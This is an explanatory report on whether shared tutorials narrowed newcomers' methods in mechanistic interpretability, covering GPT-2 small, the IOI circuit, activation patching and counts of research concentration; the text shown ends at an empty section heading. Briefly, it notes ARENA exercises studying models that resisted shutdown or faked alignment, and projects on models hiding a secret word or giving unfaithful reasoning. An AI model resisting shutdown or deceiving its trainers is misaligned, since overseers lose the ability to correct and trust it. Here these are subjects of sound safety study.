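# Did Shared Tutorials Narrow the Methods of Newcomers to Mechanistic Interpretability?

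## The model, the task and the methods at issue

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for each input). Since 2022, free notebooks, guides and courses have let people start studying the internals of language models within days. Many of these materials used the same small model (GPT-2 small), the same sentence-completion exercise (indirect object identification, or IOI) and a short list of methods, notably activation patching. The suspicion is that newcomers kept using what they had practised, and that this narrowed the field's research.

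This would matter because any one model has peculiarities. If most people learn on one model and keep working on it, their results may share its peculiarities. A second study that agrees with the first is then weaker confirmation than it looks, since both could be wrong in the same way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey for beginners, discusses the problem under the name of universality, the extent to which similar internal structures form in different models and tasks. Where universality holds, findings from a small model carry over to large ones that nobody has examined; otherwise, researchers have to investigate each model separately, task by task.

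### GPT-2 small

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (768 of them in this case), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12. A layer doesn't overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

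new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The feed-forward part of a layer (also called an MLP) works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions, which is how a name near the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key from every position so far, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then copies a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to the weights. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head "attends to" that token.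 GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

GPT-2 small was available early partly because OpenAI feared misuse of a larger version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but OpenAI held that version back and released GPT-2 small, "a much smaller model", for researchers to experiment with. (It first gave the smaller model's size as 117 million parameters and later corrected this to 124 million.) The model is still easy to get. Hugging Face counted about 10 million downloads in one month of 2026, though that figure covers every kind of use and doesn't show how many of the users were doing interpretability.

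### Indirect object identification

The IOI task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small gets this right. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They picked the task because it has some linguistic interest and because a simple recipe solves it: list the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

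"Interpretability in the Wild" used 15 sentence templates, filled at random with English first names, places and objects, each one token long. Its main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher score 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 means the model assigns the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

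Wang and colleagues traced the recipe to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out a particular task. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that this name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject") carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that they put less weight on "John" and attend mostly to "Mary". The Name Movers then copy the name they attend to into the output. Within the signal, the position of the first "John" has a larger effect than the name itself.

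The full circuit has more parts than the recipe needs.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Make the same link by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
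| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, and take over when the regular Name Movers are disabled |

That makes 26 heads in seven classes, matching the count in the 2022 paper and the head-by-head list in its appendix. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) give 28 heads, still in seven classes. Readers can check only the figure of 26 against a list, but the three-step account is the same with either count.

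Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original logit difference. They also used a harder test to check whether the circuit was complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should damage both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit failed the completeness test.

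Backup heads are part of the reason. When the researchers disabled all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. If they were right, a model trained without dropout might have weaker backups or none, and a student who had studied only GPT-2 small would have no way to tell.

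The explanation had other gaps. The circuit consists only of attention heads, yet disabling all the feed-forward parts after the first layer made the model prefer the wrong name. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version, the heads with a direct effect on the output did not all attend to the two names. The circuit did, however, suggest a way to fool the model. Because GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, and the model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

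Wang and colleagues acknowledged how narrow their work was. They compared it to the study of model organisms in biology, in which detailed work on one species leads to discoveries about others. Whether the comparison holds for the IOI circuit depends on later tests with other prompts and models.

### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers need to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, ranks activation patching as the main causal technique for this. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs, and the IOI task is well suited to these runs.

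The clean run uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and saves the activations. The corrupted run changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the one saved from the clean run. If the model's prediction then shifts back towards "Mary", that component's activation carried information that mattered to the answer.

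Here are some invented numbers. Measure everything as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run gives −3 and the patched run gives 1.5. Then:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In this example, patching one head's output closed three-quarters of the gap between the two runs. In practice, a researcher repeats this for all 144 heads, averages over many prompts and plots the results as a grid.

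Two heads in a chain can each score 0.75 for passing along the same information, because an activation from late in the model already contains the effects of clean activations earlier on. The 0.75 therefore shouldn't be read as the head's share of the work. A high score also doesn't show that the head is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it.

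The two tests can give very different results. If an output requires two heads together, restoring either one alone has no effect, so each scores 0 in the first test even though the model needs both. If either head is enough, breaking one alone has no effect, so the second test misses both. The Backup Name Movers are a real example that comes close to the second case, and they make the regular Name Movers look less important than they are.

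The choice of prompts also limits the result, because patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted text. Both of the prompts above call for a name, so a head that only signaled "a name comes next" would behave identically in each, and patching would miss it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result cannot be assumed to hold for prompts outside the set that produced it.

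The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the corrupted run scores "Mary" at 11 and "John" at 14. A patched difference of 1.5 could arise because "Mary" rose to 15.5, or because "John" fell to 9.5 while "Mary" stayed at 11. Recovery is 0.75 in both cases, but in the second the patch may only have made the model less confident in "John". Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, but they advise checking the individual scores as well.

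Such details affect which heads patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the IOI prompts in two ways, by swapping one name for the other and by adding random noise to the model's representation of the second "John". Under the same measure, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. With swapped names and the logit difference, patching one head at a time flagged only one of the three Name Movers, the heads that write the answer, though every head it flagged belonged to the published circuit. A student who runs one sweep over the heads will not recover the full circuit. Wang and colleagues found it through a long series of more targeted experiments, mostly with path patching, a variant that follows the effect of one component on another along chosen routes.

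### Sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution graphs

Patching locates where something happens, and it requires a task to begin with. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations themselves. The trouble it addresses is superposition, which Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines as a model representing more features than its activations have dimensions; a feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code". Because features overlap, reading the 768 numbers one at a time reveals little. An SAE is a second, much simpler network. Its first half takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each of perhaps tens of thousands of learned features, and its second half adds the features back together, in proportion to their strengths, to produce a copy x̂. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

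loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where no strength is below zero. The first term is the reconstruction error, which punishes a bad copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which punishes the use of many features at once, and the researcher sets the balance between them through λ. With a large λ only a few features are active on any token, which makes them easier to read, but the copy gets worse and some of what the model was doing drops out of view. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common.

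A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for producing attribution graphs, which map how learned features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. The method replaces parts of the original model with a more interpretable stand-in.

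These methods can all be used on GPT-2 small, including with IOI sentences. Researchers can therefore change methods without changing models, or the reverse, so counting only methods or only models will miss some of the differences between researchers' work.

### Four claims in one

The worry about a methodological monoculture is that most researchers use the same few models, tasks and methods, and so share the same blind spots. Saying that tutorials caused this makes at least four claims, which need different evidence: that work was concentrated, that the tutorials caused the concentration, that it lasted, and that it did harm.

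Concentration is the easiest to check, since it only takes counting. If a large share of papers and newcomers' projects relied on GPT-2 small, IOI and patching, especially all three together, that would support it. A wide spread of models and tasks would count against it. A keyword search would be too crude for this, because it would lump a paper that tests a new method on IOI and five other tasks together with a paper about IOI alone.

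Even a very high count would not show that tutorials caused the concentration. GPT-2 small is free and runs on modest hardware, and people were studying GPT-2 models before the tutorials appeared. Rai and colleagues trace the logit lens, an early way to read a model's intermediate predictions, to work on GPT-2 in 2020. The case for tutorials would be stronger if people who learned from different materials chose different projects, even with similar mentors and computing budgets. Failing that, a change in the materials followed by a matching change in projects would help. The case would be weaker if experienced researchers who never needed a tutorial made the same choices, or if newcomers moved to new methods before any course taught them.

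Beginners repeat standard exercises in every science, and that alone is not a monoculture. It would be worrying if they were still working on the same model and task two or three projects later. Totals for the whole field can't show whether this is happening, because the share of IOI projects could hold steady if nobody leaves, or if each year's beginners do one IOI project and move on while new beginners replace them. Only following the same people over time can distinguish these cases. If most of them move on quickly, the claim fails, even if the yearly share holds steady.

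Harm is the claim that people care about most and the hardest to establish. Evidence for it would include findings that researchers treated as general but that later failed on other models or prompts, and mistakes that survived because everyone was using the same set-up. Important questions that went unasked would also count, but those are very hard to observe. Evidence against it would include findings that did carry over and the benefits of having a common example. Zhang and Nanda could compare patching methods on IOI because someone had already worked out a detailed circuit to compare them with. Harm also depends on what newcomers would have done otherwise. If the realistic alternative for a newcomer with one laptop was doing no interpretability at all, a narrow first project may have harmed the field very little.

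## What the tutorials asked newcomers to do

The early materials for newcomers came from a few people who linked to one another's work. After Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team, he found little public software for reading and changing the internal activations of language models, so he wrote TransformerLens, a free library that does this. Newcomers could try it in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a web page that mixes explanation with runnable code. The notebook linked to Nanda's step-by-step guide to getting started, his long list of open research problems, and exercises by Callum McDougall. McDougall founded ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety whose coding exercises are free online.

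Nanda began the guide by apologising for linking mostly to his own resources, since hardly anyone else was making any. One exception was Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex), who wrote *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) during the winter 2022 round of MATS, a mentorship programme for junior AI safety researchers. The tutorial, about 50 lines of code, uses Nanda's library and refers readers to his guide. The use of GPT-2 small in several of these materials may therefore reflect something closer to one decision than to several independent ones.

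| Entry point | Date | Model | Task | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo notebook | Undated, about 2023 | GPT-2 small, then DistilGPT-2 | IOI, repeated random tokens | Removing heads, activation patching, attention patterns |
| Nanda's first guide | By January 2023 | GPT-2 small in an optional exercise | A paper or problem of the reader's choice | Replicating and extending a paper |
| 50-line tutorial | January 2023 | GPT-2 small, then a two-layer model | Completing a surname | Activation patching, attention patterns |
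| Open problems table | By April 2023 | Many | Many | Many |
| Nanda's 2025 guide | September 2025 | GPT-2 small for practice, Qwen3 for research | Seven suggested projects | Patching, probes, SAEs, steering |
| ARENA 7.0 | January 2026 | Varies by exercise | IOI, induction heads and others | Circuit analysis, probes, SAEs |
| ARENA 8.0 | May 2026 | Varies by exercise | As in 7.0, with more added | As in 7.0, plus activation oracles and attribution graphs |

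A tutorial has to load some model for learners to practice on, which is different from recommending that model for research. Practice can still steer people, because the code they already have is the easiest to reuse.

### From a free notebook to a first project

In 2023, a newcomer with a laptop, some knowledge of Python and no mentor could open the demo notebook in Google Colab, a free service that runs code on Google's computers. The newcomer would select a graphics processor from a menu and run the cells in order. One of the first cells loaded GPT-2 small.

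TransformerLens has no default model. Its loading command requires a model name, and the notebook lists more than 40, from one-layer toy models that Nanda trained to Meta's OPT series, which goes up to 66 billion parameters. But newcomers don't have to choose, because the notebook already fills in "gpt2-small" and the code below it runs without editing. The largest models were also hard to use because the library could not yet split a model across several graphics processors, which Nanda thought users would want to do for models above about 7 billion parameters.

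The next cells show how to intervene on the model by setting one attention head's values to zero. On a sentence from the GPT-2 paper, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. (Nanda's explanation names head 7, while the code removes head 8. A newcomer who only presses "run" won't notice.)

The next task is indirect object identification (IOI). In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and the sentence ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "John". In the corrupted prompt, John is the giver. The logit difference, "John" minus "Mary", is 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one. The code patches the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer and one position at a time. This takes about 200 patched runs, each with a recovery score between roughly 0 and 1.

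The scores form a heat map. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name matters, because no other word differs between the two prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to pick the answer. This agrees with the circuit Wang and colleagues published. The newcomer has a real result after a few minutes, using a model, task, pair of prompts and measure that someone else chose.

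Further down, the notebook includes a caution about this example. When TransformerLens loads a model, it rewrites the weights by default into an equivalent but simpler form. This form makes it easy to see that GPT-2 small adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the prompt, and that this amount is about 1.3 higher for "John" than for "Mary". So about 1.3 of the 4.28-point logit difference on the clean prompt doesn't depend on the sentence. This bias is the same in all three runs, so it cancels out of the recovery score, but it remains in a raw logit difference on a single prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences with random names, which would remove most of the bias. A beginner who copied the demo's one pair of prompts and reported raw differences would still have it in their results.

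The notebook's other example looks for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in an article, an induction head that reaches a later "Michael" attends to the earlier "Jordan" and makes the model more likely to predict "Jordan" next. The code feeds the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. It then measures how much each head attends to the token 49 places back, which is the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Head 5.5 scores extremely high on this measure.

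Nanda then shows how easily an analysis moves to another model by changing the name in the loading command and repeating this test on DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, trained to imitate it. A newcomer who followed the example exactly would learn how to switch models without using one from a different family.

Heimersheim's tutorial uses a different task, which is to find how the model completes the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" with "Hart". Heimersheim patches in the opposite direction from the demo, copying activations from a run with the surname "Carroll" into the original run. A single patch at the surname's position, just over halfway through the model, puts "Carroll" among the top few predictions and drops "Hart" to rank 1,920.

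Across all layers and positions, however, the results in GPT-2 small were diffuse. Heimersheim suspected that the model was much larger than the task needed, and switched to a two-layer model that Nanda had trained. In that model, head 0.2 attached the first name to the surname's position, and head 1.6 used that information to find the surname and copy it to the end. So one of the best-known early tutorials did not use IOI, and it moved from GPT-2 small to a smaller and more artificial model. Results from that model would not have shown whether a finding held in a larger one.

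Nanda's first guide gave newcomers three routes to a project after the tutorials: building on a paper, working on a listed problem, or reading around the field. He recommended the first to people with no preference. They were to run the paper's own model, replicate its main claims and then extend them. A good default, he suggested, was to check whether the claims transferred to other models. He offered video walkthroughs of three papers, including "Interpretability in the Wild". Someone who chose that paper would therefore begin with GPT-2 small and IOI, then move to another model if they followed his default.

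Nanda advised people who preferred a listed problem to edit existing code instead of starting from nothing. As a base, he suggested TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that tries to replicate the IOI analysis. A newcomer who wanted to know how a model completes acronyms would have to replace the notebook's prompts about John and Mary, but could keep its model and methods.

Nanda told beginners to start with small models, from a one-layer transformer to about 2 billion parameters. He considered models of 6 or 7 billion parameters painful but possible, and anything larger not worth the effort. A free Colab notebook could easily handle models up to the size of GPT-2 medium. This advice ruled out large models but didn't favour GPT-2 small over the many others in the permitted range, although the code examples did.

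### Where the listed problems pointed

Nanda's list of problems is the best record of what he thought newcomers might research, rather than do for practice. He published it as a series of posts called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online table made from those posts, has 339 rows because it gives many sub-questions their own rows. Each row has a category, a difficulty rating and a space where people could record that they were working on the problem.

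A problem counts only if its own text, not just its heading, mentions GPT-2 small or IOI, either in full or by its abbreviation. "GPT-2" without a size doesn't count. Of the 339 problems, 6 mention GPT-2 small and 21 mention IOI. Two mention both, so 25 problems (7%) mention at least one.

| Category | Problems | Naming GPT-2 small or IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 7 |
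| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 2 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 1 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 7 |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 8 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 0 |
| All | 339 | 25 |

A looser rule doesn't change the count much. "Circuits in the wild" includes a group of 11 problems headed "Extensions to IOI paper", and six of them continue that work without naming it. Counting the whole group raises the total to 31. Two problems elsewhere in the table are also about IOI in substance, one as a follow-up question and one through its example sentence. Including them raises the total to 33, still just under 10%.

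Six of the 21 IOI problems are explicitly about the task in models other than GPT-2 small, including Stanford's replications of GPT-2, tiny transformers that the newcomer would train, and GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that seemed to solve the task by a different route. Another problem in the extensions group is to test Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout caused the backup heads, by looking at GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout. Someone worried about a monoculture would want newcomers to run these checks.

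Nanda, however, advised beginners to pick problems rated A (the easiest) or B for difficulty, so they were not choosing evenly from all 339. Of the 64 A-rated problems, 4 mention GPT-2 small or IOI, or 6 counting the whole extensions group, so the easy problems as a whole are no more concentrated on these topics than the rest.

"Circuits in the wild", the category closest to what the demo notebook teaches, is different. Of its five A-rated problems, two invite readers to find a behaviour of their own, and the other three extend the IOI paper. One of those three is to check whether the same circuit arises in the Stanford models, and its entry includes a note that people should be able to copy Redwood's code almost exactly. A newcomer who had just finished the demo and wanted an easy circuit problem with a definite question would have found only extensions of the IOI paper.

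Many of the 314 problems that mention neither don't name a model at all, so they can't all be counted as projects on other models. Someone who picked the acronym problem, with the demo notebook still open, would probably load GPT-2 small. Using GPT-2 small would be almost impossible for other problems, including the 63 on toy language models, image models and reinforcement learning, and most of the algorithmic ones, which require the newcomer to train a small network from scratch.

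In the table's sign-up notes, people recorded work or interest on 12 problems, only one of which is in the IOI group, so the notes don't show a rush towards IOI either. But there are few notes, and one person wrote five of them, so they are weak evidence about newcomers in general.

### Practice on GPT-2 small, research on newer models

By mid-2024 newcomers had more code to copy. *Useful starting code for interpretability* (2024), a list of beginner-friendly notebooks, still put Nanda's exploratory demo first and highly recommended it, with ARENA's notebooks next. But it also included notebooks for steering GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which means changing the model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. Others were for similar work on Mistral and for studying Mamba, which is not a transformer.

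Nanda's September 2025 guide separates practice from research much more sharply than his first one did. He tells newcomers to spend at most a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks that can grow into full projects.

In the first month, GPT-2 small is still the practice model. Nanda wants learners to be able to code four techniques on a simple model such as this one: activation patching, training linear probes, using ready-made SAEs, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a given part of the model. He also sets a steering exercise, with GPT-2 small as the example. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs both sets through the model under study, and subtracts the average activation for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones.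 Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model writes should make its text happier, and a second language model rates whether it does.

Newcomers still practiced on the same model as in 2023, but the tutorials now taught more methods. Patching was one of several techniques, and a learner could complete the steering exercise without seeing an IOI prompt.

For research, Nanda instead recommended Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the default at the time. It came in a good range of sizes and could run with or without step-by-step reasoning. He named Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3 as decent alternatives without reasoning, and warned that the best open model changes often.

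He also suggested seven starter projects, none of which involves GPT-2 small or IOI. Three involve replicating a paper and extending it:

- finding the single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request, for instance in a model where nobody has looked;
- applying the methods of *Thought Anchors*, a paper on which steps in a model's reasoning matter most, to new prompts;
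- training probes for true and false statements, as in *The Geometry of Truth*, on a more modern model.

The other four are more open-ended. Newcomers could use attribution graphs to form a hypothesis about Gemma 2B and then test it with other methods, try to extract a secret word from models trained to hide one, explore models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, or investigate prompts where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. Nanda also listed IOI-style circuit analysis among the field's past fads, though he still thought it was worth learning about.

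The software had changed as well. In the same guide, Nanda rated TransformerLens best for models of up to 9 billion parameters and reported that version 3, then in early testing, worked well with large ones. For larger models he also recommended nnsight, a library that can run experiments on some remotely hosted models, including a LLaMA 3 with 405 billion parameters. A newcomer in late 2025 could therefore study a model thousands of times the size of GPT-2 small without owning a graphics processor, whereas in 2023 the demo notebook had given advice only on models that fit on one.

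If the guide influenced which models newcomers chose, those who used it after September 2025 should have moved towards Qwen3 and Gemma, though new models attract researchers anyway.

### ARENA adds methods and keeps IOI

ARENA teaches in person in London and puts the same exercises online for anyone to use. Its interpretability chapter has included IOI for years. McDougall wrote in *How ARENA course material gets made* (2024) that the IOI exercises should show people what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like and introduce the main ideas of circuits research. This is a reason to work through IOI once, but not a recommendation to do research on it.

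The chapter had also moved beyond circuits well before 2026. In late 2023 McDougall wrote *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of exercises for ARENA 3.0, and released it separately after talking to Nanda and others involved with MATS. The chapter therefore offered newcomers both 2022-style circuit analysis and a newer method that doesn't begin with a task.

ARENA 7.0 ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026 with 29 participants, who spent one week on transformers and interpretability. That week covered building and training GPT-style models, TransformerLens, induction heads, IOI, superposition, linear probes, SAEs, and inference-time intervention, a form of steering. ARENA 8.0, which began on 25 May, also spent one week on interpretability. It covered the same topics and added attribution graphs and activation oracles. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer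 questions in plain English about a model's activations.

In the new exercises McDougall described in *New ARENA material* (2026), students build attribution graphs from scratch, including the code that prunes them, before using a ready-made library. Linear probes were already on the 7.0 programme but now have a full set of exercises, in which students replicate *The Geometry of Truth* and Apollo Research's work on detecting deception.

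There is also a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take one to two days each. One starts from models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. In another, students examine cases in which models resisted shutdown or pretended to share their trainers' aims, and have to work out whether the behaviour is really misaligned or has a more ordinary explanation. The other three cover reasoning models, the personas that chat models adopt, and AI agents that test other models for bad behaviour.

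McDougall ties most of these sets to a paper or project but gives few details of which models students load. GPT-2 small cannot work through a maths problem in written steps, hold a long conversation in character or plan to avoid a shutdown, so the exercises on those subjects must use a more capable model. Several of the chapter's exercises also depart from the early tutorials' methods by having students rewrite or resample a model's text and observe what changes, without access to its internals.

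Students can also skip some topics on the programme. McDougall recommends one set of exercises, on building a transformer, before any of the new material, and considers the introduction to interpretability very useful for some of it. There are no other prerequisites, so a student can go from building a transformer to misaligned chat models without studying IOI.

The London programme had to fit a longer list of topics into the same five days. McDougall estimates that the three new or expanded interpretability sets alone take three to six days, so participants could not have completed them all along with the older material. The organisers changed what they taught more than what they measured. Before and after both programmes, they asked participants how confident they were at identifying circuits, and the average rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10 in January and from 4.3 to 7.9 in the summer.

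McDougall has also changed his mind about how people should use the exercises. Earlier versions of ARENA came with advice to write the code without an AI assistant. He now leans towards having most people use language models to get through the material faster, and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worth the time. Two people who "did ARENA" in 2026 may have practised different methods on different models, whereas two who ran the demo notebook in 2023 almost certainly patched the same sentence in GPT-2 small.

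## How concentrated the published research is

People don't always publish on the model they practised on. Nobody appears to have counted how many mechanistic interpretability papers use GPT-2 small, IOI or activation patching. A 2024 survey comes closest. It found that most recent papers studied weak models, but it didn't record how many of those models were GPT-2 small. Newer surveys mostly count topics or kinds of method, and the ones that count models cover wider or neighbouring fields.

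### Ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the most common item. Suppose four models account for 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of a field's papers, so the top share is 0.6. This share does not depend on how the remaining papers are distributed. It would be 0.6 whether they all used one other model or were spread across forty.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, takes every share into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

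0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

Two papers drawn at random, with replacement, have a 0.42 chance of using the same model. The worry about a monoculture is largely about this kind of overlap.

The index is 1 when every paper uses one model, and 1/n when n models are equally popular. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an effective number of models:

1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4

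This field uses four models, but its effective number of models is about 2.4, meaning it is as concentrated as a field split evenly among that many. If the 40% of papers outside the top model all used a single alternative, the effective number would be 1.9. If they were spread evenly over forty models, it would be only 2.7, because squaring each model's share gives rare models very little weight.

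The result also depends on how models are categorized. A field looks more concentrated when all sizes of GPT-2 are grouped together than when each is listed separately. Here GPT-2 small needs its own category, because a finding from it might not hold even in GPT-2 XL.

Papers that use several models are harder to count. In a made-up set of ten papers, four use only GPT-2 small, two use only a Llama model, and four use GPT-2 small, Pythia, Gemma and Llama, with Llama the largest of those models.

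| Counting rule | Share for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Papers that use it at all | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Papers that use nothing else | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Papers in which it is the largest model | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Each paper split equally among its models | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All uses of any model, added up | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The same ten papers can therefore give a headline figure of 80% or 36%, depending on the counting rule. The first rule can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index, because its shares for the four models add up to 220%. Splitting each paper equally among the models it uses gives shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for an index of 0.36 and about 2.8 effective models. Adding up all uses also works, but it gives a paper that uses ten models ten times the weight of a paper that uses one.

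The share of papers that use only GPT-2 small is probably the most useful figure for judging whether there is a monoculture, because repeating an experiment on a second model, such as Llama, at least partly guards against the peculiarities of one model.

A count should record each paper's task and method as well as its model. If half of all papers used GPT-2 small, half used IOI and half used patching, the share that used all three could be anywhere from zero to half.

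### The 2024 survey of model size and ability

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed interpretability research to find out how far it lagged behind the best models with downloadable weights. They also developed nnsight, the library that Nanda later recommended for large models, and NDIF, a service that lowers computing costs by letting researchers share remotely hosted models.

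They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a technical primer on the inner workings of transformer language models. They removed anything published before 2019 and anything without experiments on a model, such as surveys, tutorials and library reports. They also removed papers that experimented only on closed models, custom models or models that weren't transformers. That left 184 papers.

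For each paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model it studied, by number of parameters, and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. The scores came from two public leaderboards, and the researchers averaged them when a model appeared on both. A few models had no score, most of them similar to BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The researchers estimated the missing scores based on models of similar size.

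More capable open models began to appear in early 2023. Of the surveyed papers published from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% still studied no model that scored 40% or more on MMLU, where random guessing gets about 25%. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also describe a growing disparity between the sizes of the open models released and the models studied. The median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times the size in 2024. But the ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between, so the yearly medians are weak evidence of a steady trend.

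The survey is good evidence that researchers leaned towards weak models, but it doesn't show how many of them used GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL, with 12 times as many parameters, also falls below the 40% line, and so do many models from other families. The 60.6% figure would be the same whether those papers all used GPT-2 small or were spread evenly over twenty weak models. The survey also misses some uses of GPT-2 small because it records only the largest model in each paper. A paper that studied both GPT-2 small and a 70-billion-parameter Llama counts as a Llama paper.

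GPT-2 small scores well below 40%, so the 60.6% must include every paper that used it alone. At most about three-fifths of the sampled papers since February 2023 can therefore have relied on GPT-2 small alone, and the true share could be far lower. The figure does not limit how many papers used it alongside a larger model.

Custom models were also excluded, so a paper that only trained a toy model from scratch, as many problems on Nanda's list required, would not have qualified. Including such papers would have raised the share of weak models and lowered the share of GPT-2 small.

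The survey ended in 2024, so most of the literature is now too recent for it to cover. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. Even if all 27 had used GPT-2 small, they would make up only about a fifth of the two-year total.

### What newer surveys counted

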